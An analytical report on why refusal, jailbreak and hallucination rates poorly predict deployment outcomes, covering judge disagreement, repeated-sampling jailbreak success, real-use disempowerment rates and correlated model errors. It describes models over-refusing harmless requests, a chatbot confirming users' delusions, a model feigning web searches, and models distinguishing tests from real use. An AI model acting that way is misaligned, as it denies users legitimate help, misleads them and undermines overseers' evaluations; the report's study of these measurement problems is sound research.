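# Why per-interaction AI safety statistics say little about the outcomes of deployment

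## What do refusal, jailbreak and hallucination rates measure?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate answers to prompts that users write. Before releasing a new model, a developer runs many test prompts through it, counts how often the answers go wrong in some defined way, and publishes many of the counts as percentages. A refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. An attack success rate is the share of jailbreaks, or attempts to get forbidden output from the model, that succeed. A hallucination rate is the share of answers that state something false as fact, though testers differ over what to divide by.

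Refusal, jailbreak and hallucination rates are all measured per interaction, which usually means a prompt and its answer but sometimes a whole conversation. Much of what people want to know about AI concerns larger-scale effects, such as whether people who hand their work to a model lose the skill to do it, whether courts and schools change how they work, and what happens when a large part of an economy depends on a few suppliers. People disagree about how relevant these rates are to such effects, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how testers measure the rates.

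Developers collect their test results in a system card, a document released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), for example, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It has chapters on training data, on OpenAI's internal use of the models, on their ability to do work in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and the improvement of AI itself, and on safeguards. These chapters are mostly about the models and the protections around them.

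### Refusals

Every per-interaction rate depends on four choices: which prompts to use, which model and settings to test, which judge labels the answers, and which total to divide by. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords or a second language model. Changing the prompts, settings, judge or denominator can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines the refusal rate as the number of queries a model rejects divided by the number of queries in the test. (Outside contributors write the entries, and the OECD does not vet them.) This rate counts justified and mistaken refusals alike, so it depends on the mix of prompts in the test. Suppose a model refuses every harmful prompt and a tenth of the harmless ones. Its refusal rate is 55% if half of the test prompts are harmful, but 10.9% if only one in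 a hundred is. A reader given only one of these rates couldn't work out how often the model refuses harmful prompts or how often it refuses harmless ones.

The usual remedy is to score harmless and toxic prompts separately. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and a harmful compliance rate, the share of toxic prompts to which it responds with unsafe content. In one of their examples of over-refusal, a Llama 2 model declined to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program, because its response said it could not help to harm a living being. They ran 21 models with publicly available weights on four test sets, producing over 7.1 million prompt-and-answer pairs, and found the two rates almost uncorrelated across models (a correlation of −0.03). On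 one of the test sets, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and complied harmfully with 0.30% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and complied harmfully with 29.71%. Airavata, a small Indian model, refused 40.70% and complied harmfully with 11.70%, so a model that often refuses harmless prompts is not necessarily safe.

These are mostly small models, and none is a leading commercial system, so the particular numbers matter less than how they vary with the test set and the judge. Llama-3-8B's over-refusal rate was 2.8%, 4.2%, 11.1% or 17.1%, depending on which of four test sets supplied the harmless prompts. Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges to label the answers. The judges agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but rather poorly about harmful compliance (0.36). Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate on a set of hateful prompts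 was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. This tenfold difference, in the rate most people would take to be the one relevant to safety, arose largely from borderline answers, such as those that help a little after a disclaimer.

### Jailbreaks

With attack success rates there is a further choice to make, namely how many tries the attacker gets. In the common definition, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set it out, the tester allows up to K answers for each forbidden request and counts the request as a success if the judge passes any one of them. The denominator is therefore requests and not answers. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

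1 − (1 − p)^K

so that an attack which works 1% of the time per try scores 1% when K is 1 and about 60% when K is 90. The attack is no better in the second case. Real attempts are seldom independent, and some requests are harder than others, so the formula is an illustration of the effect and not a way of correcting for it.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the effect directly by giving Llama 2, an older open model, 50 forbidden requests in plain wording, with no jailbreak. In the baseline test, the success rate was 0% under every judge. They then had the model answer each request 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting. The success rate rose to 100% under a judge that looks only for stock refusal phrases, and to 50% under a language model instructed to check whether the answer was specific and convincing. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, which the keyword judge could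 not detect.

Judges can disagree even more widely. For one family of attacks on three models, the keyword judge counted 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) as successes, and the language-model judge counted 4 (2.7%). When the researchers read the selected answers from one of the three models, they found that 31 of 50 restated the request without answering it. Here the keyword judge is clearly worse. In general, though, Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong, since the two may use different definitions of success. An attack success rate is almost impossible to interpret unless the judge and the number of tries are reported with it.

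### Hallucinations

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly or say that it does not know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* cites an example from the earlier GPT-5 system card, in which one model declined to give a specific answer to 52% of the questions and another declined 1% of the same set. The first model therefore could not have been wrong on more than 48% of the questions. A scoreboard that counts only right answers gives no credit for declining rather than answering wrongly, and Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues (2025) argue in *AA-Omniscience* that most tests in effect reward guessing.

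Their own test, which the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis runs, separates knowledge from guessing. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and each model gets each question once. The subjects include law, health, business and software. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate has a different denominator, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as every question that the model did *not* answer correctly, whether it answered wrongly, answered in part or declined:

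hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The published figures need reading in this light. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59% at its highest effort setting. The rates in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from three weeks earlier, are 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. It does not follow that GPT-6.2 Astra gives false answers to 59% of questions. The rate concerns only the questions that the model failed to get right, and to obtain the share of all questions one has to multiply:

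share of all questions answered falsely = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

One model's hallucination rate can be six times another's even though both give the same number of wrong answers on the same test. A model with 90% accuracy and a 60% hallucination rate doesn't answer 10% of the questions correctly. On 60% of those, it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, so it answers 6% of all questions wrongly. A model with 40% accuracy and a 10% hallucination rate doesn't answer 60% of the questions correctly and gives a wrong answer to 10% of those, which is also 6% of all questions.

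The same conversion works for the real models. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and any two of the published numbers are enough to calculate the others, give or take about a point of rounding. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy is available only as a range. It ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so it lies between Fable's 79% and Claude Opus 5.5's roughly 65%.

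| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | False answers, as a share of all questions (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% (computed) | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65–79% (inferred) | 59% | 12–21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% (computed) | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 4–5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer false answers, because it knows more. Which model is more truthful depends on whether one cares about how often a model answers falsely when it doesn't know the answer, or about how many false answers it gives in total. Both are reasonable concerns, but readers confuse them, even in the trade press. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, described the hallucination rate as wrong answers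 divided by total answers, and gave an older Gemini model 54% accuracy and a rate of 88%. These can't be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142%. The denominator should be the questions the model failed to answer correctly, which means it answered about 40% of all the questions falsely.

Hallucination rates also depend on which questions are in the test. The test had 6,000 questions when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, and in October 2026 the firm dropped those that had become too easy to distinguish between models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% for that model at the end of September. Four weeks later, the model's rate on the revised test was 4%. The revision probably caused the drop, but it can't have affected all models equally, since GPT-6 Astra's rate only went from 51% to 50%. A test without the easy questions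 is also a poor sample of what people ordinarily ask a chatbot. Even the last column of the table covers only 3,000 chosen questions, so it doesn't show the share of falsehoods in actual use.

### From interactions to outcomes

Even if all these difficulties were solved and a developer could report the exact share of false answers in real use, we would still not know what effects those answers had. In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) present a Google DeepMind framework that sorts safety evaluations into three layers. Capability evaluations examine what a model produces, such as how likely it is to state a falsehood. Human interaction evaluations examine the people using it, including who they are, what they want from it and whether they come to believe the falsehood. Systemic impact evaluations examine the model's effect on the structures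 in which people embed it, such as social institutions, labour markets and the natural environment. Some of these systemic risks become visible only once very many people have adopted the model. The layers differ by degree, without sharp boundaries. Refusal, attack success and hallucination rates, as testers ordinarily produce them, belong to the capability layer. Most of the work in 2023 was also in that layer, which accounted for 85.6% of the evaluations that the DeepMind researchers collected, compared with 9.1% for human interaction and 5.3% for systemic impact.

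A system-level outcome is an effect of a whole deployment on people, markets or institutions, including people who never use the model. System-level outcomes lie mainly in the outermost layer, but some, such as a general loss of skill, begin with effects on individual users.

Structural risk is a narrower idea, which Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe introduced to the discussion of AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They observed that people who worry about AI tend to think of either accidents, in which a system does something nobody intended, or misuse, in which somebody uses a system to do harm. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. A structural risk arises earlier, from the way a technology changes incentives and institutions. In one of their examples, AI makes it easier to find a rival's hidden nuclear missiles, so both sides have more reason to fear a first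 strike, although every system works as designed and nobody misuses one. The common rates fit accidents and misuse fairly well. An attack success rate measures how open a system is to misuse, and a hallucination is a kind of small accident. Structural risk has no obvious rate to compute, because it can arise without anything going wrong in any single interaction.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. The researchers criticize testers for conflating measures such as refusal rates with real-world outcomes, and note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

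The thesis of this report is that per-interaction rates are weak evidence about the outcomes of deployment. Someone who learns only a model's rates should become only slightly more confident about what its wide use will do to people, markets and institutions. The rates are still some evidence, since a model that hardly ever states a falsehood will not be a large direct source of false beliefs, whatever its users are like. Yu and colleagues combine failure rates with estimates of how often the relevant prompts occur in practice, and find that systems with similar test scores can differ tenfold in the risk they imply. The failure rate is a necessary factor in that calculation, but most of the difference comes from other factors. The thesis would be wrong if models with better rates regularly went with better results for the people and institutions around them, because the rates would then be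 good evidence, however indirect the connection.

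## How many people does a small rate affect?

To turn a rate into a count, one multiplies it by the number of interactions:

expected events = rate × number of interactions

Most tests would miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 such failures daily. This expected total is the same however the failures are distributed among users, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. The rate and the volume must describe the same thing, so a rate per message must be multiplied by a number of messages, and a rate from a test by a number of interactions that resemble the test.

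### A rate from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured a rate in real use, whereas the rates for refusals, jailbreaks and hallucinations came from test prompts. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for signs that Claude was undermining users' judgment. They call this disempowerment and define three forms. In reality distortion, a user comes to hold false beliefs. In value judgment distortion, the user adopts moral judgments that are not really their own. In action distortion, the user acts against their own values, for instance by sending a relative a message that Claude wrote and then regretting it.

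To protect privacy, the researchers had models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed those irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical help. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger one, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each form. A severe rating for reality distortion means Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied made-up information. Opus gave that rating to 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the rates for the other two forms were about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which they consider a conservative figure, would have about 76,000 daily cases of severe reality distortion potential.

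Sharma and colleagues write "potential" because a transcript contains what Claude wrote and what the user replied, but seldom what the user went on to believe or do. The 76,000 conversations could distort someone's beliefs, but nobody knows how many of them do. The researchers also looked for evidence that distortion had happened, such as a user describing steps they took because of a false belief. They found evidence of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%. The first figure is about a tenth of the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential. They think these numbers are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice often won't return to the same conversation to say so. But the numbers could also be too high as a measure of what Claude causes, because a user who already held the false belief may look much like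 one who got it from Claude.

A rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, so the sampling error is only about 6% of the rate in either direction. Classifier errors could matter a good deal more. Opus came within one severity level of a human rater over 95% of the time, but this counts a moderate case that Opus rated as severe as agreement. Moderate cases of reality distortion potential were about five times as common as severe ones, at 1 in 245. If Opus rated just one in ten moderate cases as severe, those cases would make up about half of the severe total. The screening model also discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, which would lower the measured rate. The order of magnitude is probably right, but the second digit isn't reliable.

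Applying the rate to a different chatbot also assumes that people use it for the same things. About 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any form. The figure was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people use mainly for companionship could therefore have a much higher overall rate even if it answered every prompt exactly as Claude does. The rate may also change over time. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had chosen to rate, though Anthropic cannot tell whether the cause was the models, the users or a change in who gives ratings.

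### From conversations to people

A count of conversations is not yet a count of people. If each conversation has the same probability p of being a severe case, independently of the others, then a person who has n conversations meets at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

which is the formula for repeated jailbreak attempts with conversations in place of tries. Ten conversations a week come to 520 a year. With p at 1 in 1,300, the result is 1 − (1299/1300)^520, or about 33%. A third of regular users would have a conversation with severe reality distortion potential within a year.

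That is almost certainly far too high, because the risk differs greatly from one user to another. Consider a million people who each have 520 conversations a year. Between them they have 520 million conversations and 400,000 severe cases, but the number of people involved depends on how the cases fall:

| How the cases fall | Users who meet at least one in a year | Average number of cases per affected user |
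|---|---|---|
| Every conversation carries the same risk | 33% | 1.2 |
| 5% of users have 90% of the cases | 9% | 4.5 |
| 1% of users have all the cases | 1% | 40 |

A second case for the same person adds to the number of cases but not to the number of people, so differences in risk between users always bring the share below 33%. The harm isn't necessarily any smaller. A chatbot that confirms a delusion 40 times a year for one person may well do more damage than one that does so once each for 40 people, and the average rate is the same in both cases. (Independence can also fail between users, as when a shared model fails many of them on the same problem.)

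The cases probably cluster among certain users, but the researchers couldn't measure how strongly because privacy restrictions limited them to one conversation at a time. Anthropic reports that the patterns mostly involve people who repeatedly seek guidance on emotional, personal decisions. About 1 conversation in 300 contained signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and the potential for disempowerment rose with the severity. Someone who uses Claude only for code might go years without a case.

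The people affected are also unlikely to report a problem. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average rated conversation. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values on Claude's advice or moral judgments. It stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them, presumably because they still believed them.

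### Counting users instead of messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has estimates with two denominators, users and messages. In October 2025, about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Another estimate, also 0.15% of weekly users, was for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. (Social media companies tend to use yet another denominator, views of content.)

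Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* reports that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that the percentages then correspond to about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Adding the three groups together would count some people more than once, and multiplying by 52 to get a yearly total could count the same people week after week.

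Because OpenAI gives both the percentage of users and the percentage of messages with signs of psychosis or mania, we can roughly check whether those messages are clustered among a few users. If the average user sends M messages a week, each person in the psychosis or mania group sends an average of M × 0.01/0.07, or M/7, messages with such signs. If M is 28, that is about four a week. Had the same messages been spread independently over all users, about 0.28% of users would have sent at least one, four times OpenAI's figure. The true value of M may differ and the percentages are heavily rounded, but for any user base that averages well over seven messages a week, the signs are concentrated in fewer people than independence would imply.

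These figures describe ChatGPT's users, not the model's behaviour. Among 800 million people, many will be in crisis in any week, with or without a chatbot, and the estimates include no comparison with similar people who don't use one. Estimating harm would require knowing how often ChatGPT answered people in crisis badly. OpenAI estimates that an update to the model reduced answers that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject, but it does not give the remaining rate. A 65% reduction could leave anywhere from a few hundred to a few hundred thousand bad answers a week.

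Rare conditions are also hard to count, because a small rate of false alarms can outnumber the true cases. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, and a detector finds all of these but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other messages. In a million messages, it will flag 100 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so the apparent rate will be about 11 times the true one. OpenAI makes the same point using a medical test for a rare disease, and says that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

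### When a test finds no failures

Often a test turns up no failures at all, which doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate p is about 3/n for small p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 300,000 failures a day at 100 million conversations a day. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,300 takes about 3,900 clean trials. The rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use and that the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches only half of them,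 the limit doubles to 6/n.

This matters most for catastrophic failures, since even one may be too many. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing it, but it would happen about ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations.

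Since testing at the scale of real use is impractical, researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare events from small samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt which a model refuses once may still have a small probability of getting a forbidden answer. They estimated this probability for each prompt in a sample and found that the highest values rise in a regular way as the sample grows. By fitting a line to the ten highest values, after a suitable transformation, they could predict the highest values in a much larger set. The chance that at least one of n prompts gets a forbidden answer, with one answer to each, is

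1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where every prompt has its own probability. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to succeed.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for deciding whether a danger is worth worrying about, but a forecast of 1% would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The sets of prompts they made forecasts for were at most about a thousand times as large as the samples, and the sets and samples came from the same source. They did not study what happens when real users write different prompts from those in the test.

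A newer method splits a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model's answers pass a modest threshold of severity, then how often those answers also pass a higher one, and so on. Three steps with a probability of one in ten each give a combined probability of one in a thousand. The researchers applied this to a costly but undramatic fault, answers that run on far too long, and needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate its probability. But they generated the prompts at random from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading the results as estimates of how often the fault occurs in real use. Both methods can estimate the probability of rare events from a small sample, but the estimates apply to prompts like those tested, which may differ from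 the prompts people write.

### Why test rates differ from rates in real use

Test writers choose difficult prompts to find faults, so their results are a misleading measure of how common those faults are. In OpenAI's test of over 1,000 hard conversations about mental health, the updated model met the guidelines 92% of the time and its predecessor 27%. The updated model's 8% failure rate should not be applied to the 560,000 people who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI warns that the error rates in its tests are not representative of ordinary use.

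The size of an improvement in testing might still carry over to real use, and OpenAI's figures offer a way to check. The failure rate in that test fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in real conversations. For emotional reliance, the reduction was 94% in the test and an estimated 80% or so in real use. For suicide and self-harm, it was 61% in the test and an estimated 65% in real use. Failures fell in both settings in all three cases, but the reductions were similar in size only for suicide and self-harm.

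Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made a broader comparison, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next response. They used the rate of bad behaviour in these responses to forecast the rate after release, then compared the forecasts with what actually happened. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's standard set of prompts that had caused trouble before covers only forbidden content, such as sexual material. For those kinds of misbehaviour, the replayed conversations got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the standard prompts.

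The rates predicted by the replays were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst prediction was for how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Over 100 million conversations, that would mean 35,200 cases instead of 1,700. Replaying did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it did better where the rates changed substantially. So even with prompts from real users, a developer's estimate of the number of failures can easily be wrong by a factor of several.

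Models can often tell a test from real use and may behave differently in each. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests. It classified at least 98.9% of conventional test material as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

Users who get a refusal or a poor answer can also rephrase the question and try again, and those who persist are often the ones who most want the answer. Repetition works against ordinary users when they need a model to be right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When models had to succeed consistently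 across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, the average for the same five fell to 85.8%.

The testers kept only the questions that at least one model had got wrong in a trial run, so the set is not a sample of everyday use. The drop is still relevant to anyone who uses a model repeatedly for the same routine job. If each attempt independently succeeds 97% of the time, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 54%. In practice, failures tend to cluster on particular tasks, so some users would go a long time without errors while others would encounter them repeatedly.

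Most tests also use short exchanges, so they can miss harms that develop slowly. In one group of severe cases that Sharma and colleagues describe, over some 30 to 50 exchanges or more, Claude endorsed users' beliefs that they were victims of surveillance or conspiracy, and the beliefs grew more elaborate. A single-prompt test would cover only the start of such a conversation. According to Anthropic, its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time. However, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts when they simulated several further turns. Their replays already began from real conversations, some with many earlier messages, but the graders labelled only the final response. A belief that builds up over fifty exchanges might not be evident in any one of them.

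Finally, an average can hide a small group of people or prompts for which the model does badly. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) scored 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, using both the average harm score and the average over the worst 5% of prompts. They report that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the worst cases. Yet the models rank in the same order on both scores, except that two neighbours swap places, so in this test the average was a good guide to which models had the most harmful worst cases.

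The rate of harmful answers would be a poorer guide to how many people are harmed if the same answer were harmless to most people and harmful to a few. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, argue that this is normal in psychiatry. In their example, a patient with paranoid schizophrenia tells a chatbot that a drug cartel is after him and asks what to do. Advice to call the police or go into hiding would suit most people who wrote such a message, but it may reinforce this patient's delusion. The case is hypothetical, and Garcia and colleagues don't estimate how common such cases are. A judge who saw only the text would probably rate the answer safe, and testing any number of additional prompts wouldn't correct that.

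Even if a judge knew each user's condition, an average would barely show the problem. If 1 conversation in 300 involves a severely vulnerable user, as in the Claude study, a random sample of 1,000 contains about three such conversations. A model could fail in half of them and still have an overall failure rate of about 0.17%.

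## When does adding up interactions give the wrong answer?

Multiplying a rate by a number of interactions gives the expected number of failures. People often estimate harm the same way. They assign each interaction an amount of harm, usually zero, and treat the sum as the harm of the whole deployment:

total harm = h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N

Adding up interactions assumes that each one contributes its own harm, independently of the rest. A random sample of interactions is then enough to estimate the total. But if the harm of one interaction depends on others, it may cause a different amount of harm in deployment than when tested alone, and testing more interactions in isolation won't correct the difference.

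### Correlated failure

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to read scans, and each has a 1% chance of misreading a certain type of case. The expected number of hospitals that misread it is 10, whether or not their errors are independent. If the errors are independent, the actual number will usually be between 4 and 16. If every hospital uses the same model, there is a 99% chance that none of them misreads that type of case and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

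The variance of the number of failures is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

where n is the number of hospitals, p is the chance that each one errs, and r is the average correlation between the errors of two hospitals. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, describes how far the number typically lies from 10:

| Correlation r | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent tools) | 3.1 |
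| 0.01 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 31.6 |
| 0.4 | 63.0 |
| 1 (one shared model) | 99.5 |

The formula multiplies r by n − 1, so a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to notice between two hospitals, more than triples the standard deviation across 1,000 hospitals.

The spread matters when harm grows faster than the number of simultaneous failures. If ten hospitals misread a type of case, a patient can get a better second opinion elsewhere, and doctors who compare results may notice the problem. Neither safeguard works if every hospital makes the same mistake. Suppose that harm is proportional to the square of the number of hospitals that err. The expected square is the variance plus the square of the mean, which is about 110 for independent tools and 10,000 for a shared model. The shared model's expected harm is therefore about 90 times as great, at the same error rate. The square is arbitrary,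 but a shared model does worse under any rule that makes harm grow faster than in proportion to the number of failures. Its one advantage is that the supplier can correct the error everywhere at once after somebody finds it.

No test of a single model can measure r, because r depends on which models everyone else is using. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the language models that businesses access through a programming interface.

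Buying from different suppliers also helps less than one might expect. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine families and found an average correlation between their errors of 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different families. With those average correlations, the standard deviation in the hospital example would be between 61 and 68, though these are rough upper figures because errors as rare as 1% would probably be less correlated.

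*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. So r can increase even as each model's error rate falls.

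Models also make correlated errors in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models on 568 questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that when models writing in the programming language Rust referred to modules that do not exist, 55% of the invented names came from more than one model. Some of this correlation arises because hard questions are hard for every model. The hospitals would still face that part of the correlation, because the same patients have hard cases whichever model reads their scans.

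Even an accurate value of r doesn't determine how often all the systems fail at once. For example, systems A, B and C could each fail half the time, with A and B failing independently. If C fails only when exactly one of the others does, all three never fail together. If C fails only when A and B have the same result, all three fail together a quarter of the time. Every pair has a correlation of zero in both cases. Chen found that 67 models all gave wrong answers to the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

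### People whom every system fails

Correlation also affects who suffers from the failures. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three companies consider the same ten excellent candidates, and each wrongly rejects two. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no offers. If no two companies reject the same person, everyone gets at least two offers. The error rate is 20% in both cases.

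Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, had proposed a measure of how far a group of systems goes wrong on the same people:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

Independent failures would give a homogenization of 1. Toups and colleagues made the same comparison for commercial services that recognise speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text, with three services for each task. In one set of speech recordings, the services failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings. If these failures were independent, all three services would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%, a homogenization of almost 5. On all 11 datasets, the share of cases on which every service failed was higher than would be expected from independent failures.

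Toups and colleagues then studied services that improved between 2020 and 2022. On one dataset, Amazon's sentiment service corrected 303 of its earlier mistakes, but at least one rival had already got each of those cases right. Across all the improvements, cases that both rivals failed made up 27% of the mistakes available to correct but only about 10% of the corrections. The error rates of individual services fell, but most of the benefit went to people who could already have got a correct result from a competitor.

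The cause of homogenization is less clear. Bommasani and colleagues trained some groups of models on the same data and others on separate samples from the same source. Sharing data generally increased homogenization but barely changed error rates, so somebody looking only at error rates could not have told the groups apart. Sharing a large pretrained model, which developers then adapt to different tasks, gave mixed results. For images, models trained from scratch were more homogeneous than models built on a shared one, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

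Kim and colleagues simulated hiring using real résumés, with each firm interviewing the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. With 20 firms using a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may simply have been unsuited to the job.

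*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) raises a good objection to treating this as a harm of shared algorithms. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be without a job however many algorithms the firms use. A shared algorithm may change which ten they are, but it does not reduce the number of jobs. Another simulation by Kim and colleagues supports part of this argument. When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs liked their jobs better, on average, if every firm used the same model. The best candidates received several offers and could choose among them.

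I find no comparable limit in medicine, where one patient's misread scan does not free a correct diagnosis for someone else.

 

Hedden and Raghavan also accept the objection that several algorithms together can draw on more information than one algorithm of the same quality. A firm could in principle combine them all into a single better algorithm, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt this is practical.

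### Changed behaviour

A tool can also change what people do, so that the rates from before its arrival no longer apply. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, an earlier paper by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), models a case of this. Two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

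If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the second name on the shared list. If it uses its own ranking instead, its first choice will often still be available, and under fairly general conditions that person is better on average than the second name on an equally accurate shared list. The second firm therefore benefits from ranking candidates independently. A more accurate competitor makes it worse off, because the competitor is more likely to have taken the best candidate.

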